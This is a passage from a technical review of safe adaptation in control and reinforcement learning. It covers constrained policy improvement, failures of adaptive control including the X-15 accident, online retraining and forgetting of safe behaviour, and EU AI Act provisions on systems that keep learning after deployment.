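The sum is the cost so far, *d* is the cost limit, and *Q* is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy, with a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 25 and, ignoring discounting, the machine has incurred a cost of 10. If *Q* is 12, the total is 22 and the machine may take the new action. Once the accumulated cost reaches 14, the same *Q* gives a total of 26, and the prior policy takes over.

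SOOPER trains the new policy in its learned model and ends each simulated episode as soon as the prior policy would have to take over. The new policy then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from that point, so it learns to avoid handing over when it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability and that the average loss of reward per episode shrinks towards zero.

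SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five simulated tasks in which the prior policy came from different dynamics. It was also trained directly on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five runs, the reward rose to about twice that of the prior policy, while the average cost stayed within the limit. This is strong evidence that a policy can safely improve on a real machine after leaving the simulator, although a limit on average cost still allows occasional episodes to exceed it.

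The race car faced only one shift, from simulator to reality, and it happened before learning started. The theory behind both ActSafe and SOOPER assumes that the dynamics then stay fixed. New data can only remove models from the set of plausible models, so if the car lost grip partway through learning, the true dynamics could end up outside that set. Neither method has an ageing margin like TVSafeOpt's. Wendl and colleagues also list learning without resets between episodes as an open problem, and a car on a public road would have to learn this way.

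### Why the first step needs outside knowledge

Each of these methods needs some knowledge that it cannot gain by exploring safely. Suppose a controller is about to try an action under new conditions, and nothing limits how much those conditions may differ from the old ones. Its data are then equally compatible with the action being safe or disastrous, so no calculation from those data can guarantee that the action is safe.

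An action that was safe before the shift may no longer be safe. The controller therefore needs a safe starting action and a limit on how much conditions can have changed since that action was shown to be safe. For this limit, TVSafeOpt assumes a maximum rate of change, ETSO assumes a backup that works in all possible conditions, and SOOPER assumes a maximum gap between simulator and reality. Held and colleagues could start their arm without a safe policy because they assumed a maximum for the damage at low torque.

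For the car in fog with 40 metres of visibility, the limit could be the lowest friction coefficient that any road might have. If the coefficient can't fall below 0.3, the car can always stop in time from about 15 metres per second. If it can fall to 0.1, the highest safe speed is 8.9 metres per second, and if there is no lower limit, no speed above zero is safe.

The car must also be able to reach its safe starting action. If friction drops to 0.1 while the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, slowing to 8.9 metres per second takes at least 11 seconds and 164 metres, which is four times the distance its sensors cover.

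## Adaptive control and its failures

Engineers built controllers that adapt during operation decades before reinforcement learning was applied to physical machines. An adaptive controller uses a fixed formula and continually adjusts a few of its parameters to reduce a measured error. It does not need to detect a change or diagnose its cause, and it usually takes no actions just to learn. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to autopilots of the 1950s, when fixed settings did not suit aircraft that flew at widely varying speeds and altitudes. The MIT rule of 1958 adjusted the parameters in the direction that reduced the error fastest. It could make a system unstable if the adjustment lagged behind the measurement, so researchers in the 1960s began to derive update rules from stability proofs instead.

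### Following a reference model

In model reference adaptive control, the designer specifies how the machine should respond, and the controller adjusts itself until the machine responds that way. Take a warehouse cart moving at speed *x*. Drag slows it at a rate *dx*, where *d* is unknown, and the motor adds an acceleration *u*. The cart, the reference model and the controller are

$$\dot x=-d\,x+u,\qquad \dot x_m=-2x_m+2r,\qquad u=2r-\theta x$$

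where a dot means rate of change, *r* is the commanded speed and θ is the adjustable number. The cart matches the model exactly if θ = 2 − *d*. The tracking error is *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ, and the update law is

$$\dot\theta=\gamma\,e\,x$$

where γ is the adaptation gain. If the cart moves forward faster than the model, θ rises and the motor pushes less.

Suppose the cart drives at 1 metre per second from carpet, where *d* is 1.5, onto a smooth floor, where *d* is 0.5. The right value of θ jumps from 0.5 to 1.5. If θ stayed at 0.5, the cart would speed up to 2 metres per second.

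The proof that adaptation works uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures how far the whole system is from where it should be. Let θ* be the right value of θ. Then

$$V=\frac{e^2}{2}+\frac{(\theta-\theta^*)^2}{2\gamma},\qquad \dot V=-2e^2$$

The update law cancels the term containing the unknown parameter error in the second equation, so *V* falls whenever there is a tracking error. Because *V* cannot fall below zero, the squared tracking error summed over all time is finite. If the command is bounded, the tracking error therefore tends to zero.

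The proof gives a much weaker guarantee for the first few seconds. If the tracking error starts at zero, it never exceeds the initial parameter error divided by √γ. With γ = 1, this bound is 1 metre per second, which is as large as the error without adaptation. Solving the equations numerically gives a peak error of about 0.45. The cart would therefore exceed a speed limit of 1.2 metres per second soon after leaving the carpet, without contradicting the proof. Raising γ to 100 lowers the bound to 0.1, but θ then overshoots to about 2.2 and oscillates 1.6 times a second.

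The proof also does not show that θ reaches its correct value. If the cart stands still, *x* is zero and θ stops changing, even if θ is wrong.

### Drift during quiet operation

When a controller has two adjustable numbers, the right values can also be impossible to determine even if the machine is moving. For example, suppose a machine follows ẏ = −*y* + 2*u*, with a reference model ẏₘ = −3*y*ₘ + 3*r* and a controller *u* = *k r* − *K y*. The right values are *k* = 1.5 and *K* = 1. But if the command *r* is constant, the output settles at the command whenever *k* − *K* = 0.5, so *k* = 10.5 and *K* = 10 give the same settled output as the right values.

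Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Let **φ** be the list of signals that multiply the unknown numbers, here *r* and *y*. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length *T* and a positive α such that

$$\int_t^{t+T}\boldsymbol\varphi\,\boldsymbol\varphi^{\top}\,d\tau\;\ge\;\alpha I\quad\text{for every } t$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. In words, every window has to contain enough movement in every direction to tell the parameters apart. A constant command fails because *r* and *y* become equal. A command that rises and falls makes *y* lag behind *r*, which separates them.

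Persistent excitation is necessary and sufficient for the parameters to converge. Since good tracking doesn't need it, Annaswamy and Fradkov conclude that a controller can guarantee safe behaviour before it has finished learning. That is true if "safe" means that all signals stay bounded and the error eventually vanishes, but these properties don't ensure that the cart stays within its speed limit.

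Without excitation, small disturbances can push the estimates in directions that the data do not constrain. Tracking stays good until the estimates make the control loop unstable and the machine suddenly oscillates. The oscillation supplies the missing excitation, so the estimates recover and the oscillation stops. Control theorists call this bursting. Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) found such bursts in several well-known algorithms and recommended inputs that contain many frequencies.

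*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) shows that a small disturbance can cause a large prediction error. Suppose an algorithm estimates θ from *y* = *w*θ + *d*, where *w* is a measured signal and the disturbance *d* never exceeds 0.01. The true θ is 1, but the algorithm allows estimates up to 5. While *w* is 0.0025, a disturbance of 0.01 produces the same data as θ = 5 with no disturbance, so the estimate moves to 5 without any visible error. When *w* later rises to 10, the prediction is wrong by about 40. A disturbance ten times smaller can cause the same error if the initial *w* is also ten times smaller.

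Such a burst is a worst case, since the disturbance has to mislead the algorithm in a specific way. But Tsakalis proves that it can happen for a broad class of algorithms, and attributes it to their common goal of fitting recent data rather than to any particular update law. The largest possible burst grows with the range of parameter values that the algorithm allows.

### Dynamics the model leaves out

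The stability proofs also assume that the model has the right form. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) tested what happens when it doesn't in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They simulated the two-parameter machine described above with an extra lag of roughly an eighth of a second that the controller's model omitted. Real machines always have some lag like this, from motors, sensors or bending parts.

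A large command that oscillated 2.6 times a second made the system unstable. At that frequency, the lag delayed the response by half a cycle, so each correction reinforced the error. The system remained stable when the command oscillated at half that rate, with a slightly larger amplitude.

A designer can avoid dangerous commands, but not disturbances. In another of their simulations the command was zero and the sensor had a small constant error. The output settled for a long time while the feedback gain *K* kept growing, until the system became unstable. The update law explains why. With a zero command, *K* grows at a rate equal to the square of the measured output, which is never negative, so every disturbance pushes it the same way. In the simple model any positive *K* is stable, but with the extra lag the limit is about 17. For a sensor error of 0.1 and an adaptation gain of 1, the drift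 works out as follows:

| Feedback gain *K* | Measured error | Time since start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.65 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 6 hours |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.8 days |
| 17 | 0.003 | 8.3 days |

The measured error shrinks until the system becomes unstable, so a monitor tracking only this error would show steady improvement up to that point. Unlike a burst, the oscillation that follows does not correct the estimate, because it increases the measured output and makes *K* grow even faster.

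Rohrs and colleagues report disturbances of only a few millionths in their simulations, which seems too small. With their stated adaptation gain, a constant error of 3 millionths would take about 25 million years to push *K* to its limit. A constant error can still push *K* to its limit, as the mechanism requires, but it does so slowly when disturbances are tiny.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms they examined was fit for practical use. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, considers practitioners' distrust of adaptive control justified, but treats the Rohrs result as one of several failures with known explanations and remedies. He adds that a model learned under one controller is valid only for a limited range of others. The simple model here works well at *K* = 1 but is useless at *K* = 17, and the data that the adaptive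 controller collects at *K* = 1 contain little evidence of this.

### The loss of the third X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that the US Air Force and NASA flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. Only the third of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. It raised its feedback gains as far as it could, lowered them when it detected the start of an oscillation, and raised them again when the oscillation stopped. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) notes that pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the other two, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

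On 15 November 1967 the third X-15 broke up on its 65th flight, killing the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight from telemetry and radio transcripts.

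One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Adams reported computer and instrument warning lights 21 seconds after the arcing started. Ground control acknowledged the report but let the mission continue, and twice told him he was looking "real good" while the aircraft slowly yawed to the right.

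The pilot had switched his main attitude display from its normal mode to one that pilots used only occasionally. When he took direct control of the small steering thrusters, he probably read the display as if it were still in its normal mode, and he didn't correct the yaw. He also forgot to disengage the MH-96. The aircraft entered a spin at about 230,000 feet and near Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014).

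The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to structural loads from this oscillation. They attribute the accident as a whole to the electrical fault and to the failure of the aircraft's systems and ground control to alert the pilot to the fault's consequences. They judge that the aircraft could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted the mission. Warnings therefore came early, but the response to them failed, and the adaptive system then made the situation unrecoverable.

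Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight to study the controller's role, modeling the electrical fault as a sudden loss of 80% of the right elevator's effectiveness. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path, spun, and developed a similar oscillation, but unlike the real aircraft, it never recovered from the spin. They concluded that the fault had moved the aircraft's dynamics too far from what its designers assumed for gain adjustments to compensate. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault.

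Their modern controller estimated how much of the tracking error came from control surfaces already at their limits and adapted only to the rest, so it did not raise its gains in response to errors that higher gains could not remove. Their claim that a modern controller would have made every X-15 flight safe goes beyond the evidence. They assumed the 80% loss, and a better controller would not have fixed the display or the decisions on the ground. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), more cautiously examines how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

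NASA remained interested in adaptive control after the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the design of the Space Launch System, the agency's heavy rocket, includes an adaptive system based partly on the X-15's.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to limit the parameters with projection, a rule that stops an estimate at the edge of an allowed range. In the example above, it could hold *K* below 10. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that a standard adaptive controller with projection keeps every signal bounded. The result holds for any command and for a class of omitted dynamics that includes the Rohrs example, but bounded signals can still be too large for a particular machine.

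A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is small enough to be noise. With a dead zone of 0.05, the drift in the table would never start, and a sensor error of 0.2 would push *K* only to 1.5. The designer has to know how large disturbances can be, and the controller ignores real changes that cause errors smaller than the dead zone. Dead zones are also less useful when the machine keeps changing. Tsakalis shows that the true parameters can drift while the signals are too small for the change to be detected, and the error appears only when the signals grow again.

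Slower adaptation avoids oscillations like those of the cart with γ = 100, but the adjustment takes longer. Rohrs and colleagues report that filtering the machine's output does not remove the basic problem, and that filtering the tracking error only lowers the dangerous frequency. Adding excitation makes the estimates reliable but shakes the machine. Dual control is designed to resolve this conflict.

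L1 adaptive control estimates disturbances as fast as the computer allows, then passes the resulting correction through a low-pass filter before it reaches the motors. The estimates can therefore oscillate without shaking the machine. Hovakimyan, one of the method's developers, says this separates adaptation from robustness, because the estimator determines how quickly the controller learns and the filter determines how much unmodelled lag it can tolerate.

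Critics object that little adaptation is left. The cart shows why. Let σ stand for everything the reference model omits, so that ẋ = −2*x* + *u* + σ. If the estimator is fast enough to know σ almost perfectly, and the filter responds at a rate ω, the controller reduces to

$$u=2r-\omega x+2\omega\int (r-x)\,dt$$

This formula describes a proportional-integral controller with fixed gains, a standard industrial design that corrects both the present error and the accumulated error. L1 can still work well, and a systematic way to choose ω is useful. But L1's success in a flight test is weak evidence that adaptation helps unless the test also includes a well-tuned fixed controller for comparison.

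### Adapting a learned model

All these methods require a formula with a few unknown numbers, and nobody has a simple formula for how gusty wind pushes on a drone. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) learns one. Before deployment, a neural network learns a set of functions φ of the drone's state that are useful in every wind. In flight, the controller estimates the wind's force as

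$$f\approx a_1\varphi_1(x)+a_2\varphi_2(x)+\dots+a_n\varphi_n(x)$$

and adapts only the coefficients *a*, which depend on the current wind. During training, the method discourages the functions from carrying information about which wind the data came from, so that this information ends up in the coefficients.

The network needed only 12 minutes of flight data. In wind-tunnel winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, the drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than drones using leading nonlinear and adaptive controllers.

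Because the coefficients enter linearly, the designers could also prove that errors shrink exponentially, up to a remainder that depends on disturbances and on how well the functions fit. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that adapting only the last layer of a network is common because the usual kind of Lyapunov function still works, whereas very few proofs cover networks whose inner layers adapt too. However, no choice of coefficients can represent an effect that the learned functions lack, such as that of a broken propeller if all the training flights used intact ones.

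### What applies to neural network policies

Bursting can happen to any policy that keeps learning from its own quiet operation, whether or not it uses linear formulas. The policy can lose knowledge that those data don't test while its recent performance looks excellent. An adapting neural network therefore also needs informative data or a limit on how far it may move from a tested version. Actuator limits can also mislead a network, since training on the errors they cause may teach it to command even more from a motor already at its limit.

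Projection is harder to transfer. An engineer who knows the machine's lag can calculate that *K* must stay below 17, but nobody knows how to calculate a comparable limit for a network's weights. Han and Feng's policy adapts through a short list of inferred numbers, which can at least be limited to the range seen in training, although this doesn't prove stability.

The Lyapunov guarantees depend most heavily on known structure. The standard proofs assume that the designer knows which way the input pushes the machine. If a fault reversed the cart's motor, the update law would respond to excess speed by raising θ, which would now make the cart accelerate. Coursey and colleagues cite the need for a known model structure, often one that is linear in the unknowns, as a main reason to use reinforcement learning. Model-free adaptive methods remove much of that need, but they typically don't retain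 what they learn, so a drone that returns to a wind it has already adapted to has to adapt again.

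## Retraining a policy while it operates

A neural network policy trained by reinforcement learning can also adapt by continuing that training on the working machine. This needs no mathematical model of the machine, but engineers usually freeze a policy before deployment. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, attribute this practice mainly to unstable learning, the large amount of data required, the bias in data that a policy collects for itself, and the danger of trying out actions on real equipment.

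### What can go wrong in an update

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the value *V* of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from there. An update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. A simple estimate of the advantage is

$$A=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

where *r* is the reward, *s* the state before the action and *s*′ the state after it. Suppose a car takes a bend fast and earns a reward of 1. Its critic learned on dry roads and values the approach to the bend at 48 and the middle of the bend at 50. Ignoring discounting, the advantage is +3, so the update encourages fast cornering. If the road is now icy and the middle of the bend is really worth only 10, the advantage should be −37. The critic can learn this only from what happens after the car enters the bend too fast.

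Each update may also use very little data. Josifovski and colleagues used 64 episodes per update in simulation but only 10 on a real robot. If each episode has a 5% chance of a crash, about 4% of 64-episode batches contain no crash, compared with 60% of 10-episode batches. A crash-free batch contains no direct evidence of the danger, so an update based on it may make the machine faster.

Learning also makes behaviour more varied. During training, a policy typically draws its actions at random from a distribution, while a frozen policy can always take the most likely action. If a car's steering angle varies around the intended one with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, about 1.2% of decisions are off by more than 5 degrees, or about one every four seconds at 20 decisions a second.

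Finally, training on new conditions can erase what the policy learned under old ones, because the same weights produce its behaviour in both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a delivery robot that retrains for a month in an empty warehouse gets no data on avoiding people, so its training won't correct updates that damage that skill.

### Retraining that starts automatically

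*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) presents a method that automatically determines when a robot should start and stop retraining. It builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model to predict future observations and rewards. The policy trains mostly inside this model, so it needs far less experience on the real robot.

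While the robot operates, the model predicts the next 15 steps. The method then calculates the average prediction error for each measured variable *x*:

$$e_{t,x}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\left|\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|$$

where the hat marks a prediction. Averaging over all variables gives the observation residual, and the same formula applied to the reward gives the reward residual. Retraining starts if either is more than three standard deviations from its running average. The robot keeps operating, and the method retrains both the world model and the policy on data from after the change only.

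The method stops retraining when the reward, the residuals and several training signals have settled. One signal is the typical size of the advantages, which stays high while the policy is still finding better actions. No single signal is enough; for example, the policy may appear to have finished learning because its world model does not yet include the difficult situations.

The method worked quickly in most of the simulated tests. In ten runs with a two-legged walker, Domberg and Schildbach halved the gear ratio of one random joint. The walker was walking again within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes, although it still tripped occasionally. They then cut the speed of all three actuators in one hind leg of a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to a third. The robot tripped repeatedly and sometimes fell. On average over nine runs, its gait became steady after about 5,000 steps, or four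 minutes, and the last run finished retraining 17,000 steps after the damage.

Domberg and Schildbach also show a failed ANYmal run in which the signals never settled, so retraining eventually stopped without success. Recognising the failure is useful, but the robot still has a damaged leg and now has a policy altered by the unsuccessful training. They see no fundamental obstacle to the method adapting to any change, given enough time and a suitable learning algorithm, but the failed run is a reason to doubt that the present algorithm can do so.

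The physical test used a one-tenth-scale car that made 20 decisions a second. Its policy had learned to drive in 10 million simulated steps, with a reward for speed and a penalty for hitting the edge of the track. On the real track, the car drove jerkily, often came too close to the walls and crashed. Its driving stabilised after about 10,000 steps, or 8 minutes. A full-sized car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 10 kilometres in that time.

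Retraining continued until about 40,000 steps after the move to the real track. For most of the last 25 minutes, the policy was mostly learning to drive faster, and later also tried cutting corners more closely. A designer concerned with safety could have stopped retraining much earlier. Similarly, Domberg and Schildbach write that an inspection robot with a faulty joint may only need to learn enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A rover on another planet, where there is no mechanic, may have to keep learning despite the risk.

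They next put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce grip. The reward dropped by about 20%, and the car sometimes spun out of control in bends, but the observation residual barely rose. The prediction error for the car's rate of turning had a clear peak, but averaging over all the variables probably hid it. Suppose there are 20 variables whose errors vary independently, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If one error rises to 3, it is almost seven standard deviations above its mean. The average of all 20 rises only to 1.1, which is 1.5 of its own standard deviations above normal and would not trigger an alarm.

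The car retrained anyway, perhaps because the method also monitors reward, and learned to drive slightly slower. Retraining took about 10,000 steps, again roughly 8 minutes.

Domberg and Schildbach report rewards and prediction errors but not the number of crashes, so their results show that the car recovered, but not how much harm the recovery caused. They acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent still has to make a mistake several times before it learns not to repeat it. They consider such unconstrained exploration unacceptable in most real applications and suggest adding safe reinforcement learning or a supervising controller.

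### Forgetting safe behaviour

Domberg and Schildbach discard old experience, arguing that a car that kept training on data from before the socks might continue to take bends too fast for longer. But old experience is valuable if the old conditions return, or if it includes safety rules that still apply.

Coursey and colleagues compared eight algorithms on three simulated benchmarks in which conditions change and then recur:

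- *Damaged Half-Cheetah.* A two-legged robot has to run as fast as possible without exceeding 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps, it loses its front or back leg or gets it back.
- *Damaged Ant.* A four-legged robot has a limit of 2.6 metres per second and loses its two front or two back legs.
- *Safe Continual World.* A robot arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug in its way. The task changes every two million steps, and the sequence runs twice.

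In the running tasks, each step above the speed limit has a cost of 1. In the arm tasks, the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies on its side.

The baseline was PPO, a standard algorithm that discourages large policy changes in any one update and ignores safety costs. Three of the other methods came from safe reinforcement learning. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the cost limit into each update, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID adjust the weight on cost according to how well the policy meets the limit. Experience replay mixes old data with new and is meant to prevent forgetting. The remaining three methods used elastic weight consolidation.

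### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, makes it costly for training to change the weights that mattered most for an earlier task. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here θ* holds the weights saved at the end of the earlier task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F* measures how important each weight was. To estimate it, the algorithm runs the old policy for *N* steps, calculates how sensitive the logarithm of each chosen action's probability is to that weight, and averages the squares of these sensitivities *g*:

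$$F_i\approx\frac{g_{i,1}^2+g_{i,2}^2+\dots+g_{i,N}^2}{N},\qquad g_{i,n}=\frac{\partial\ln\pi_{\theta^{*}}(a_n\mid s_n)}{\partial\theta_i}$$

Suppose the new task's loss for one weight is half the squared distance from its new ideal value. With the penalty, training moves the weight 1/(1 + λ*F*) of the way there. If λ is 1, a weight with *F* = 9 moves 10% of the way, while one with *F* = 0.1 moves 91%. The network can therefore learn the new task mainly by changing weights that mattered little for the old one.

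*F* measures influence on actions, whether or not those actions were safe, so EWC alone can preserve unsafe behaviour as strongly as safe behaviour. Coursey and colleagues tried two ways to correct this. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward, so the policy learns safer behaviour before EWC protects it. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged but divides each step's contribution to *F* by one plus that step's cost, so unsafe steps count for less.

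The table gives averages over five runs. Forgetting is the reward lost on returning to a task, relative to the reward gained by learning it. Costs are comparable only within a benchmark.

| Method | Half-Cheetah reward | Half-Cheetah forgetting | Half-Cheetah cost | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
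| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | not trained | not trained | not trained |
| EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

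Safe EWC had the best balance of results on the two running robots. Its cost was clearly lower than CPO's on the Ant, but the difference on the Half-Cheetah was well within the variation. Safe EWC and the three safe reinforcement learning methods earned similar rewards on the Ant, between 2,676 and 2,709. Forgetting on the Ant was low except with CPO (0.30), because most methods were still improving and often did better when a task returned.

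Cost-Fisher EWC did not prevent violations. In the running tasks, a step above the speed limit has a cost of 1 and still counts half as much as a safe step, so the method protects much of the unsafe behaviour. Experience replay had a low cost mainly because the robot learned so poorly that it rarely ran fast enough to break the limit.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. They suggest that this worked badly because the cost term was too weak, but the results match those of EWC without a cost term in every printed digit. More likely, the recorded cost entered the loss as a constant, which has no gradient and so cannot change the policy however large it is.

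### Violations when a task begins

In the training curves Coursey and colleagues examined, all methods broke the safety limits more often at the start of a task, although the limits had not changed. A policy can stay within a speed limit without representing the limit separately. It may have learned only which movements keep the speed below 3.2 metres per second with a missing leg, and those movements may be too fast once the leg is back.

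The arm results show that forgetting can be part of the problem. CPO's cost rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the same change recurred. If the arm had retained what it learned about avoiding the mug while pushing the button, the second rise should have been much smaller or absent. Safe EWC had no such spike around these changes.

However, Safe EWC completed only 14% of the arm tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. A mug stands between the arm and its goal, and each step with the mug on its side takes 450 points off the reward. An arm that barely attempts the task can therefore score better than one that risks touching the mug. If the arm is doing so little, its low cost is weak evidence that the policy remembers how to act safely. Costs also varied widely between runs and tasks, with a standard deviation of 92,071 for CPO, so the size of the difference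 in cost is very uncertain.

The agents also had access to the time of each task change. EWC needs this information to save the weights and calculate *F* at the right moment. If a monitor detected a change late, the saved weights would already reflect some training on the new conditions, and the episodes used to calculate *F* might come from those conditions too.

### Staying close to a robust policy

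Safe continual domain adaptation, a method from Josifovski and colleagues, first trains a policy in simulations with widely varied physical parameters so that it learns to cope with many conditions. As the policy then adapts to the real robot, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps the weights that mattered in simulation close to their values from that training.

A safety critic estimates future cost the way an ordinary critic estimates future reward. If cost is clearly above the limit, updates only reduce cost, and if it is clearly below, they only increase reward. Near the limit, updates do both, and if the two goals conflict, the method removes the part of each update direction that works against the other goal. Suppose the reward direction is (3, 1) and the cost-reducing direction is (−1, 0). Removing the conflicting part turns the reward direction into (0, 1), which leaves cost unchanged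 to a first approximation.

In the main experiment, a KUKA arm used two joints to reach a target and stay there. An episode ended if a joint reached a safety limit. The policy had trained on four targets in simulation. On the robot, it adapted to one target at a time over 100 episodes of up to ten seconds each. The cost limit during adaptation was a tenth of the limit in simulation.

When trained for reward alone, the arm learned to speed up, overshoot the target and hit the joint limits. It did not recover, even when EWC kept the policy near its starting point. Staying close to a robust policy was therefore not enough without the safety critic. With the critic, the average cost stayed within the simulation's limit and later fell to the stricter one. To do this, the arm moved more slowly or stayed further from some targets, which reduced its reward.

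Without EWC, the safety-trained policy adapted faster but became worse at the targets it was not practising. Only the full method improved on the original policy's overall performance across all four targets. It was slower to become safe where the original policy performed poorly, because EWC also held back changes the policy needed.

In a harder task, the arm had to grasp a 5-centimetre box without hitting its stand. On the real arm, the frozen policy succeeded in 20% of attempts and the adapted policy in 60%. In a realistic simulation, success rose from 20% to 40%. The average penalty for safety violations fell from 0.1 to 0.0 per step, rounded to one decimal place. Adaptation took 100 episodes of up to 20 seconds each, or at most about 33 minutes of movement.

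These results are promising but probably rest on few attempts. Josifovski and colleagues used five training runs, and all the success rates are multiples of 20%, as they would be with one test grasp per run. If the counts were one success in five without adaptation and three in five with it, a difference at least this large in favour of adaptation would occur about a quarter of the time even if adaptation had no effect. The robot stopped after a collision and had joint limits set 10 degrees inside the mechanical ones, so its safety during learning did not depend on the policy alone.

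The method assumes that real changes stay within the range of the simulations, and it cannot detect when they fall outside it. Keeping the policy near its starting point could then prevent the change in behaviour that the new conditions require.

### Freezing the policy and retraining offline

The usual alternative is to keep the policy frozen, record data from the machine, and train a new version elsewhere. Engineers can then test the new policy under both old and new conditions before any machine uses it. These tests can directly reveal forgotten safety behaviour, whereas EWC only limits how much the weights change.

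Offline retraining also keeps every machine in a fleet from repeating the same mistakes. Suppose a policy has to crash five times before it learns to avoid a new hazard. A thousand machines that learned separately would crash 5,000 times. If engineers pooled the recordings, five crashes might be enough for the whole fleet, provided the new policy reached the other machines before they met the hazard. The fleet would also share one tested policy, as with software releases to robotaxis, instead of a thousand different ones.

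The main drawback of offline retraining is delay. If collecting data, training and testing take two weeks, the old policy remains in use throughout unless the machine stops or switches to something simpler. Offline retraining therefore suits slow wear, or changes that a machine can handle by slowing down or stopping, but it is little help to a drone that loses thrust in mid-flight.

Recordings and simulators still leave some uncertainty about the new policy. Recordings show the results of only the actions that the old policy took. A simulator can estimate the results of other actions, but it may differ from the real machine. Domberg and Schildbach's car crashed after such a move from simulation to a real track, so a new version may need its own cautious first runs.

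### European rules on learning in service

The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after they enter service. These systems include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems for a separate list of uses, such as protecting electricity networks. Article 15 of the Act requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This concern applies to a learning controller because its actions determine which data it learns from. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible robustness measures but sets no numerical limit on violations during learning.

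A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. *Article 43* makes an exception for learning systems if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes.

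A provider could probably use this exception most easily for adaptation within a tested range, such as adjusting a few coefficients within fixed limits. EWC would be harder to document because its penalty discourages large changes without ruling them out. Open-ended retraining for unforeseen conditions fits the exception worst, because the provider cannot say in advance what the policy will learn.

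The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the separately listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The regulation did not postpone Article 43, but the compliance checks that article requires have little practical effect until the duties apply. Systems that only optimise performance do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A controller that only saves energy in a cooling plant may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

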